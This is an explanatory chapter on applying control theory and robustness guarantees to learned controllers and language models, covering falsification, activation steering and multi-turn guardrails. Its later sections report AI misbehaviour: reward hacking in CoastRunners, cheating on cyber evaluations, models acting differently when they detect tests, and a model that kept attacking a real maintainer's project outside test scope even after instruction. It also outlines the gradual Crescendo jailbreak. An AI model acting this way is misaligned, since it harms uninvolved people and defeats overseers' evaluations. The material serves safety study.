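An engineer can alter the simulator itself instead of disturbing a system within a fixed one. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes each altered simulator by a list of parameters δ, such as masses or wind strength, with δ₀ as the normal values. A controller tolerates δ if every possible run under δ has an STL score of zero or more. Its *tolerance* is the largest set of parameter values it tolerates, much as Meira-Góes and colleagues define robustness by the largest deviations a controller withstands.

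This set can have any shape, and calculating it for a neural network in a complex simulator is impractical. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the violation closest to δ₀, because they consider small deviations more likely than large ones. Their search has two layers. The upper layer proposes values of δ, and the lower layer searches for the run with the lowest score at each value. The upper layer uses those results to move towards small deviations that cause a violation.

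An existing falsifier can attempt the same task in a single layer by minimising the sum of the score and the distance from δ₀, but this can return the wrong deviation. Suppose one deviation has a distance of 0.10 and a worst score of −0.01, while another has a distance of 0.30 and a worst score of −0.50. The sums are 0.09 and −0.20, so the search selects the second, although the first already breaks the requirement and is much closer to δ₀.

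Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated tasks. They also tested a version of the two-layer search that measures how much a controller's worst run changes in direction between the normal and the altered simulator. For a car that has to stay between two boundaries, two deviations at similar distances had almost the same worst scores, 0.130 and 0.125. Their similarities to the normal worst run were 0.900 and 0.995, which suggested that the deviation with the lower similarity was the better direction to search. The table gives the distance of the closest violation that each search found in three attempts of up to 10,000 simulations each.

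| Task | Parameters changed | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Both masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Driving in a circle | Force, response to speed and steering commands | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Driving between boundaries | Response to speed and steering commands | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
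| Adaptive cruise control | Car's mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Keeping a water level | Flow into and out of the tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The plain two-layer search found a closer violation than the one-layer search in all five tasks where both could run, though the difference was only 1 percent for the water tank. Adding the similarity measure improved the results in four of the six tasks and worsened them in the other two. There were only three attempts per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

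The distances depend on how each task's parameters are scaled, so they can be used to compare searches on one task but not to determine which controller is most robust. Each distance is also only an upper limit on the smallest deviation that causes failure. In the landing task, the controller fails in simulation at a distance of 0.020 from normal, but an even smaller deviation might also break it. The small-gain theorem and the upper bound on μ give a lower limit, a size of error below which no failure is possible. An engineer who has both limits knows the range in which the smallest failure-causing deviation lies. For a neural network in a complex simulator, usually only the search result is available.

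An engineer can still use the violations to retrain the controller, for instance by widening the ranges used in domain randomisation, or to build a monitor that warns when the real system approaches one.

### What a simulated failure or pass shows

A simulated failure may be an artefact of the simulator, because a search can exploit the simulator's quirks just as a policy can during training. If an error in the physics engine lets vehicles pass through a kerb, a search through thousands of runs may well find it.

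Engineers can check for such artefacts because they have the complete run to examine. Lee and colleagues reviewed their simulated near-collisions and found several that were less realistic than they appeared in simulation. The simulator omitted the traffic alerts that real pilots receive before the first instruction to climb or descend. These alerts make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely. In another encounter, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. But the conflicting messages among three aircraft matched a problem the developers already knew about.

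A simulated pass is harder to check than a simulated failure. If a simulator leaves out the one-second delay in a car's speed readings, the strong cruise controller will pass every test, however thorough the search, and then oscillate on the road. The ACAS X tests simulated sensors without noise, so they could not reveal failures that depend on noise.

STL scores offer some protection against simulator error if the engineer knows how accurate the simulator is. Suppose every simulated distance is within 0.5 m of the real one. The lowest distance is then also within 0.5 m, and so is the score for staying 2 m away. A run that scores 0.6 m would be safe in reality, while one that scores 0.4 m might not be. The 0.5 m bound is hard to establish because small errors can grow as the controller reacts to them. Recht points out in *Reticulating Splines* that two systems with nearly identical behaviour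 can perform completely differently in a closed loop.

More detail does not always make a simulator more useful. Recht mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion worked as well as a more accurate one. A model has to be accurate where it matters to the controller, but Recht thinks it is usually impossible to know in advance where that is. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* accordingly covers fitting and validating the model before falsification. *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation* proposes a falsification method that combines simulators of different accuracy and can run the slow, detailed one only on the cases that seem most likely to fail.

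The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. Putting a real car among virtual vehicles, as in the 2023 track tests, is a partial check because it removes errors in the model of the car but keeps any errors in the model of the traffic. Matched tests also need to be repeated, because a real system may behave differently each time. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, note that reproducing a test can be essentially impossible for real systems with randomised planners.

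Suppose an engineer reruns 30 simulated failures and 30 simulated passes on the track. If 12 of the failures do not recur there, about 40 percent of the simulator's failures are probably artefacts. If all 30 passes also pass on the track, the engineer can be 95 percent confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than about 10 percent of such passes would fail in reality. To show that fewer than one in a million would fail, the engineer would again need three million tests without a failure, this time on the track.

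## Treating language models as controlled systems

A stability proof starts from a plant whose condition can be described by a few numbers, such as an angle and a speed. A language model has no obvious short list like this. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computing each token involves billions of numbers. To apply control theory, researchers must first choose the model's *state*, the information at one moment that determines how the system can evolve.

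### What could serve as the state

Researchers have tried four main choices, and each brings its own input, output and disturbance.

| State | One time step | Input | Output | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text so far | One token | Tokens that someone adds | The latest tokens | Chance in the choice of tokens |
| The activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next | One layer | A vector added to the activations | The strength of a feature such as toxicity | Differences between prompts |
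| The weights | One training step | The update to the weights | A score for the model's behaviour | Noise from training on random batches |
| A summary of the dialogue | One turn | A filter or a changed reply | Whether the dialogue is still safe | The user's messages |

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the first choice. At each step, either someone or the model adds a token to the text, so the state grows by one token per step, whereas a car's state has a fixed size. Nothing leaves the text, so an early mistake can influence every later token. In a car, only the present speed matters, and a past error disappears once the controller has corrected it.

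Training from human feedback can also be described as a control loop. In *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), the model is the plant, people's preferences are the feedback signal and the reinforcement learning algorithm is the controller.

### Perrier's proposal

Perrier (2025) makes the most general case for this approach in *Out of Control*, a position paper which argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier complains that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also lack a common scheme for showing where in a system each safeguard acts and how safeguards affect one another. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to regulation, with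 something to measure and something to adjust at each. Control theory would supply the mathematics, such as robust control for unfamiliar inputs and Kalman filters for making the most of scarce human feedback.

A toy model shows how two of the layers could fit together:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)
y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of weights, u is the update that training applies, and y is a single score for behaviour, such as toxicity. The coefficients c are known, and ξ and v are Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a linear quadratic regulator uses the estimate to choose the update. Perrier concludes that together they achieve the lowest possible expected cost. This follows from the *separation principle*, which lets an engineer design the estimator and the regulator independently. The principle applies here because the system is linear, the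 noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic.

The model has a problem even on its own terms. If training makes no update, the weights stay where they are apart from noise, so the score shows the same combination of weights at every step, however long the filter watches. Suppose there are two weights with independent noise, and the score depends only on the first. The controller can hold the first weight near its target, but the second drifts unseen. If the noise is typically 0.01 per step, the second weight will have drifted by about 1 after 10,000 steps. The filter's uncertainty about it grows without limit, so the steady solution that Perrier's formulas call for does not exist. A second behaviour that depends on the second weight could change completely while the score stayed on target. More scores would help, but each adds at most one visible combination, and a real model has billions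 of weights. (If the weights also moved by themselves in a known way, one score could in principle reveal more.)

Perrier's toy model also reverses what developers know. It treats the weights as hidden and their effect on behaviour as known, but developers can read every weight in their own language model. They don't know the complicated nonlinear function that relates those weights to behaviour, which the toy model replaces with the linear readout c. Because the readout is linear, a given change in the weights always has the same effect on behaviour, so the toy model cannot represent a behaviour that appears only past some threshold. Minimising expected cost also doesn't guarantee robustness, as Doyle's example of an optimal controller with a 1 percent tolerance showed.

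Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for such methods, and replies that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. But these methods need a description of the uncertainty, and nobody has an uncertainty set for the function from weights to behaviour. The proposal is more convincing as a way to organise the subject, since we can ask what each safeguard measures and what it can change without relying on the linear model.

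### How far a prompt can push the output

Bhargava and colleagues tested how much influence the input has when the text is treated as the state. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They used three older models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Prompts of up to ten tokens worked at least 97 percent of the time when the target was the token that actually followed in Wikipedia, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. When the target was drawn from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46 percent of the time with Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

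These figures are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far a prompt can correct the output of a single attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. This limit grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, so if the existing text pulls the head's output too far from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it.

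The experiments show that the input gives a great deal of control over the next token, but they cover only one token at a time, so they do not show that a prompt can steer a whole conversation. This control helps a developer who writes the prompt, but an attacker who can insert text has it too.

### Feedback on the activations

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. Researchers record the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and add a multiple of the difference at each layer. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that common versions of this method amount to proportional control, with the layers playing the part of time. Like the proportional cruise control that settled at 98 km/h, they leave a remaining error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added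 the other two terms of a PID controller, so the steering vector at layer k is

u(k) = K₁r(k) + K₂[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K₃[r(k) − r(k−1)],

where r is the difference between the averages and the K's are gains.

Nguyen and colleagues gave two open models 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and used a classifier to judge the results. On Llama3-8B, their method cut the toxic share from 5.8 to 0.7 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the best proportional method. On Gemma2-2B, it cut the share from 4.2 to 0.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent, but that difference was within the spread between runs. The idea of a lasting error also fits a language model less well than a car. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated it partly on an untrained network with 150 layers, but most models have far fewer, so an error may not have time to settle.

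Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this PID method is effectively open-loop. It calculates the vectors in advance from averages, so they do not depend on the prompt the model is processing.

Their own method measures how strongly the feature is present at each layer and corrects it in proportion to its gap from a target. To choose the gains, they approximate each layer as a linear function and solve the linear quadratic regulator problem. They also tested a PID controller that uses the live measurement. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations in their tests.

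| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| PID, calculated in advance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID, live measurement | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Linear quadratic regulator, live measurement | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The PID method of Nguyen and colleagues did not help on the Qwen model, but live measurement made a large difference there. On the other two models, live measurement alone changed little, and most of the further improvement came with the regulator's gains.

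The steering had side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, *perplexity*, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 9.0 to 12.3, a sign of less natural writing. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-32B towards truthful answers to questions based on common misconceptions, its combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 55 to 85, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 83 to 75.

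Skifstad and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the activations can stray from their intended path. The bound adds up the error each layer introduces, multiplied by how much later layers magnify it. It requires a limit on how far each layer departs from its linear approximation, which they estimated from samples. The bound held in all ten runs they tried on Gemma-2-2B, but these runs don't guarantee it, because a sampled maximum can be too low. Even a guaranteed bound would cover only the activations, and inferring that a text is harmless because a feature is weak would still rest on experience.

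A single direction may also be too simple to describe harm. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a *control barrier function*, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must keep the function's value from falling too quickly, so that the state never crosses the edge. Here the function is a learned nonlinear classifier of the model's activations. Using linear classifiers instead more than tripled the rate of harmful outputs.

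### Keeping a dialogue inside a safe set

Many attacks on chatbots spread over several turns. In one called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. A controller that checks each message separately can miss such attacks, so several groups have defined a state for the whole dialogue. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks a few risk variables, such as how far the topic has drifted and how much the model's refusals have softened. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, feeds similar variables into a state machine with formal safety rules. Its specification calls the result "structured safety monitoring" rather than full verification, because the classifiers that supply the variables can be wrong.

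A barrier function can also act on the dialogue. *TRACE* (2026) describes NBF-LLM, which blocks any turn that a learned barrier function predicts will make the conversation unsafe. Its developers trained the function on attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo, and *TRACE* then used it to protect Llama-3.1-8B. The nominal model therefore came from a different plant, and the two language models are not guaranteed to respond alike.

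Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to bound the probability that a dialogue stays safe under attack. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever happened before it, all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is 60 percent after ten turns and 36 percent after twenty. To improve the bound, they group dialogues into clusters and use separate probabilities for staying in a cluster and moving between clusters. If staying is 98 percent safe, moving is 70 percent safe and a 20-turn dialogue moves three times, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24 percent. Using 90 percent for every turn would give 12 percent.

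They applied the method to six models released in 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured under Crescendo, 5 turns | Measured under Crescendo, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 32% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 22% | 65% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 18% | 62% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 13% | 55% | 38% |
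| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 8% | 46% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues call these bounds certified, but the theorem requires the worst probability over every safe state, and they estimated it from 100 samples per cluster. The figures are also inconsistent with the published formulas, under which the combined bound in the table can never exceed the bound from clusters alone because it includes an extra factor below 1 for every move. For Llama-2 over five turns, the combined bound is 36 percent and the bound from clusters alone is 34 percent.

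The theorem covers only attackers who change up to five characters of an expected message. Crescendo changes the message's meaning, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although every model did better against Crescendo than the bound.

### A language model above a physical loop

The problem looks easier when the language model supervises a machine that already has a good controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems and recommends that the language model set only targets, limits or gains, every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller keeps the machine stable. The language model's faults then resemble familiar faults in control over a network. A slow answer acts as a delay, a failed call leaves the controller on its last setting, and a confident but wrong answer acts as a disturbance.

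They derive a template from this. They write the setting as the ideal one plus an error, and assume the error stays below some bound. If a small change in the controller's settings causes a proportionally small change in its commands, the error reaches the machine as a bounded disturbance. If the loop is also stable in a suitable sense, a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation, so the system stays near its intended course.

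Suppose the deviation x shrinks by a fifth at each step, while the language model's error adds e:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + e(t), with e never larger than 0.1 in size.

If x is within 0.5 of zero, the next value is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so x never leaves that range. In general, the limit is the largest error divided by 1 − 0.8.

Language models rarely come with an error bound that always holds. If a bound holds with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, the probability that it holds through 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. At least one error in the loop will almost certainly exceed the bound assumed in the proof.

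The system can recover from one such error. If a single error of 1 occurs when x is 0.5, x jumps to 1.4 and returns to within 0.05 of its usual range 13 steps later. But a setting stays in force until the next call to the language model, and if the same error of 1 persists for many steps, x climbs towards 5. The model may also repeat a mistake that is still in its context, so it is doubtful that errors are independent. Without assuming independence, a designer who wants 99 percent confidence over 500 steps needs a bound that fails at most once in 50,000 steps. By the 3/n rule, confirming that takes about 150,000 trials without a failure.

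Du and Chan call their argument "a design template, not a theorem", and consider the missing error bound the field's most important open theoretical problem. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated probabilities can't be used as the bound. The template also guarantees only that the machine stays within the bounded error of the behaviour its settings specify. If the model mistakenly sets a greenhouse to 12°C instead of 21°C, a good controller will keep it at 12°C.

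The survey finds that guarantees are strongest when the language model does its work before the machine starts, for example by writing controller code that engineers then verify. Guarantees are weakest when a model such as the vision-language-action policy RT-2 sends movement commands directly to the robot.

### Distance between meanings

In the greenhouse, the error is a temperature difference of 9°C. When the model's output is a sentence, it is not clear how to calculate the error, because there is no agreed distance between meanings. Control theory uses distance to define a small disturbance, a margin and a bounded error. Du and Chan express the difficulty in terms of rounding, asking "what is the quantization error of a sentence?"

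Counting changed characters gives a precise number, but it is a poor measure of how much an instruction has changed. Deleting four characters, including a space, turns "Do not open the valve" into "Do open the valve", which reverses the instruction while staying within the five-character limit that Liu and colleagues used. "Keep the valve shut" means the same as the original but falls far outside that limit. Small formatting changes can also alter a model's answer, so prompts that differ by only a few characters may not produce similar behaviour.

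An *embedding*, a learned list of numbers that represents a text, is better for recognising paraphrases. Liu and colleagues used one to define their dialogue state. But an embedding can place a statement close to its negation because both are about the same topic, and which of two texts is closer to a third can depend on the embedding used.

Many researchers avoid the general question and use a learned score for one property, such as toxicity. The score gives the controller a number to regulate, but if it is biased, the loop settles at the wrong level, as it would with a faulty speed sensor. The choice of score also affects the results. When Liu and colleagues replaced their keyword detector with a neural classifier, the five-turn bound for Llama-2 fell from 36 to 33 percent, while its measured safety under Crescendo rose from 55 to 59 percent.

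*Conformal prediction* requires only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, not a measure of distance between meanings. For example, a robot's planner may choose between several written plans and give each a probability. An engineer collects 99 tasks with known correct plans, records the probability the planner gave each correct plan, and uses the tenth-lowest as the threshold. On a new task, the robot keeps every plan whose probability is at or above the threshold. If the new task comes from the same source as the 99, the robot has at least a 90 percent chance of keeping the correct plan. If only one plan is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

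The guarantee is an average over tasks and covers only one decision at a time, so the 500-step calculation applies here too. It also fails if the tasks change, as they may in a closed loop, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in the 99 trials.

Conformal prediction limits how often the planner is wrong, but the template also needs to limit the harm a wrong plan can do. A wrong plan might leave a parcel at the wrong door or send a robot arm through a window. Du and Chan therefore recommend adding a safety filter, often based on a control barrier function, that checks each command and changes it as little as possible to keep the machine in its safe set. The filter measures the safety margin in physical units, such as metres or newtons, so it doesn't have to interpret the sentence that led to the command. A chatbot's output is text, so its filter has to fall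 back on a learned score.

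## What a robustness guarantee assumes

Suppose an engineer has proved that a controller is stable, or has run a long series of tests without a failure. To conclude that the system will perform well in use, the engineer relies on five premises:

1. The stated requirement captures what people want.
2. The uncertainty set contains what will happen.
3. A usable model of the system and its surroundings exists.
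4. Someone can compute the guarantee at the scale of the real system.
5. The system behaves in use as it did in the test.

A proof can be valid even if one of these premises is false. The system may still work, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that it will. If each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 50 percent.

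### The requirement captures what people want

A robustness guarantee covers the property engineers specified, which may differ from the one they wanted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that a substantial gap between the two is hard to avoid when specifying open-ended tasks. Optimisation can exploit such a gap. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where it earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race. If engineers had proved that this agent's score would stay high in any current, they would have proved that it would keep circling rather than finish the race.

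A measure can mislead even without such tricks. Suppose a designer scores 1,000 policies, and each score is the policy's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero. On average, half of the winner's score is then error, because picking the highest score also favours errors that raise the score. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Language models also game their tests, and in July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity capabilities.

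Robust control mostly avoids this problem by setting only minimum requirements. An engineer can require an aircraft to stay above its stall speed, or a robot to stay at least 2 m from people, without defining a good flight or a useful robot. Such requirements are much easier to state than whole goals, and most of the proofs described so far concern them.

Minimum limits can still miss some harms. A warehouse robot that must never touch a person might push a shelf onto one. The engineer can add a rule that nothing the robot moves may touch a person, but only after anticipating the problem. To specify harm in general, Dalrymple and colleagues would need formal definitions of harm and causation. They point to theoretical proposals for each, and suggest using several specifications together, or a probability distribution over specifications, because any single one may be wrong. The case for minimum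 limits is therefore strong when the harm has a physical measure, such as a distance or a temperature, and much weaker for a rule such as "do not manipulate the user".

### The uncertainty set contains what will happen

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space, so its control surfaces could be powerful at one moment and almost useless a minute later. To handle this change, the third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then kept the gain near that level, so its designers did not need to know in advance how strongly the aircraft would respond to its controls.

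On the aircraft's 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the nose drift off course, probably after misreading an instrument, and at about 230,000 feet the aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet in a steep dive. As it fell towards 60,000 feet, the force from a given movement of the control surfaces grew eight or nine times, so the controller needed to reduce its gain sharply, but it didn't. The surfaces were already moving at their maximum speed, the nose swung up and down more and more violently, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

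The MH-96 could adapt to a very wide range of flight conditions, but not to control surfaces reaching their limits, a problem that also contributed to the JAS-39 accidents. The 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence of safety too, because by the 3/n rule they showed only that the loss rate for similar flights was below about 5 percent.

In a series of papers from 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle argued that this kind of failure is common in highly engineered systems, a theory they called *highly optimized tolerance*. A designer with limited resources directs them at the disturbances that seem likely. This makes the system efficient and robust to those disturbances but can leave it fragile to others. One of their models is a forest in which the designer places firebreaks.

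In a simpler example, a forest is a 100-hectare strip where fires have always started in the western half, and a designer can build ten firebreaks. Evenly spaced firebreaks make eleven blocks of 9.1 hectares, and any fire burns one block. If the designer instead puts all ten in the western half, with the last on the boundary, a fire in the west burns 5 hectares, about half as much, but a fire in the east burns 50. This second layout is better on average only if fewer than one fire in eleven starts in the east.

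This trade-off is unavoidable when the designer already uses every resource fully, as with Bode's integral. Many real systems have slack, though. For example, an eleventh firebreak in the east would reduce the worst loss without making anything else worse. The argument is a good reason to suspect that a finely tuned system has hidden weaknesses, but it does not show where they are or that they are serious.

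Engineers can reduce their dependence on a complete list of disturbances by adding a monitor and a simple backup controller. The monitor watches the main controller and switches control to the backup before the system leaves the region where the backup can keep it safe. This arrangement is called *runtime assurance*. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version called the Simplex architecture. Sha's practical example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

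Suppose a learned planner drives a robot at up to 2 m/s among fixed obstacles, and the brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s each second, so it can stop within 1 m. A monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second, with an error of up to 0.1 m, and applies the brakes at any reading of 1.5 m or less. In the worst case, one reading is just above 1.5 m when the true distance is 1.4 m. The robot travels 0.2 m before the next check and another 1 m while braking, and stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle. This holds whatever the planner does, so the uncertainty set only has to cover the brakes, the sensor and the obstacles. The guarantee doesn't cover a wet floor that halves the braking force, where the robot needs 2 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

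The best flight evidence comes from the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force has fitted since 2014 with a system that continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. The system takes control at the last moment when the climb would still clear the ground, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. If it acted earlier, it would interfere with deliberate low flying, and pilots might switch it off. It has saved at least ten pilots, including a trainee who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in 2016.

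In those rescues, the untrusted main controller was a human pilot. There is less evidence for learned controllers. Between December 2022 and September 2023, machine learning agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in 21 test flights for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Pilots on board could take over, but according to DARPA they never needed to during the dogfights, so the dogfights provide little evidence about how well a handover would work.

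A monitor also has to act while recovery is still possible. The X-15 programme had no recommended way to recover from a spin at such speeds, so a backup controller would have had to take over well before the spin began.

### A usable model exists

The braking robot needs only a formula for stopping distance, but there is no comparable formula for recognising pedestrians. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would need a mathematical rule for which arrays of pixels show one, and anyone who had that rule could use it in place of the network. The proof would also need a model of the street that includes an unknown number of people and vehicles with unknown intentions. For language, there is also no agreed way to measure the distance between meanings.

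Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no model will be exact, so they propose covering what is unknown with a *conservative over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real world might do and perhaps more. For example, a car's model might treat every unclear shape as a person, but then the car also brakes for shadows. If one camera frame in 10,000 contains a shadow that might be a person, and the camera takes ten frames a second, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

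Modeling a small part of the problem is often enough. The robot's monitor uses a range finder and does not need to know whether the obstacle is a person or a pillar. A monitor can also check the model while the system is running, as Ammann recommends in *Safeguarded AI*. If the robot measures that its brakes now slow it by only 1.5 m/s each second, it can lower its top speed to 1.7 m/s and still stop within 1 m. This works for errors that show up before they do harm, but a robot that has not braked since the floor got wet has no measurement of how well it brakes on the wet floor.

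None of these methods helps much when the harm depends on what a person understands, believes or decides. Engineers can use a range finder to check that a robot stopped in time, but they have no instrument for checking that a chatbot's advice was harmless.

### The guarantee can be computed at the scale of the real system

Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard. The controller with 250,000 certified neurons was controlling a made-up plant with five states. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht says that finding the best plan from uncertain measurements is at best PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. A designer who wants a safe plan may not need the best one, but even checking safety can be very slow.

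Proofs about ordinary software have also taken a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, compared with many millions in a modern car. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its code meets its specification, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

The reply is that AI can now do much of this work. Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, because a small, carefully examined program checks each step. An unreliable AI system can therefore search for the proof without a mistake getting through. Ammann expects the same division of labour for learned certificates such as neural Lyapunov functions. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the computer scientist David Dalrymple says that such a checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than an ordinary test, because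 the code has to be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones.

Some stability certificates are hard to check, including Lyapunov functions made of ReLU neurons. An AI system that proposes one may therefore leave the slowest part of the work to the checker. To avoid this, it would have to find a certificate that is easy to check or supply a detailed proof with it.

Automatic proof also makes the specification more important. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list every time satisfies this requirement, and the proof is easy. The company also has to require that the output cont

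ain the same items as the input. Ammann similarly argues that, as machines take over the proofs in large projects, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

### The system behaves in use as it did in the test

A certificate for a neural network applies to one set of weights, so retraining the network makes the certificate invalid. Retraining can also remove a safeguard. UK AISI studied openly available protein AI models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found in October 2026 that the filtering worked but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on new data.

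The surroundings can also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them, the million miles no longer represent the conditions the car drives in. They conclude that developers of powerful AI should assume the data will shift, partly because the AI itself will create new situations.

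Models that can identify tests are a newer problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and never breaks it in tasks it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests, it breaks the rule in 2 percent of tests and 18 percent of real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but would provide no information about the failure rate on real tasks.

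A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so this is not an estimate of how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

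In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this explained the attack. They replayed the situation in a simulation, starting from a summary of the model's work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four of these, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

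A tester who only asked questions would therefore have got reassuring answers from a model that went on to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details to check this. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, as three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

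The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, made no attacks in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to newer models' better results, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found more signs of such recognition in Opus 5.5's reasoning. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Newer models do not always behave better, even in tests. In separate simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

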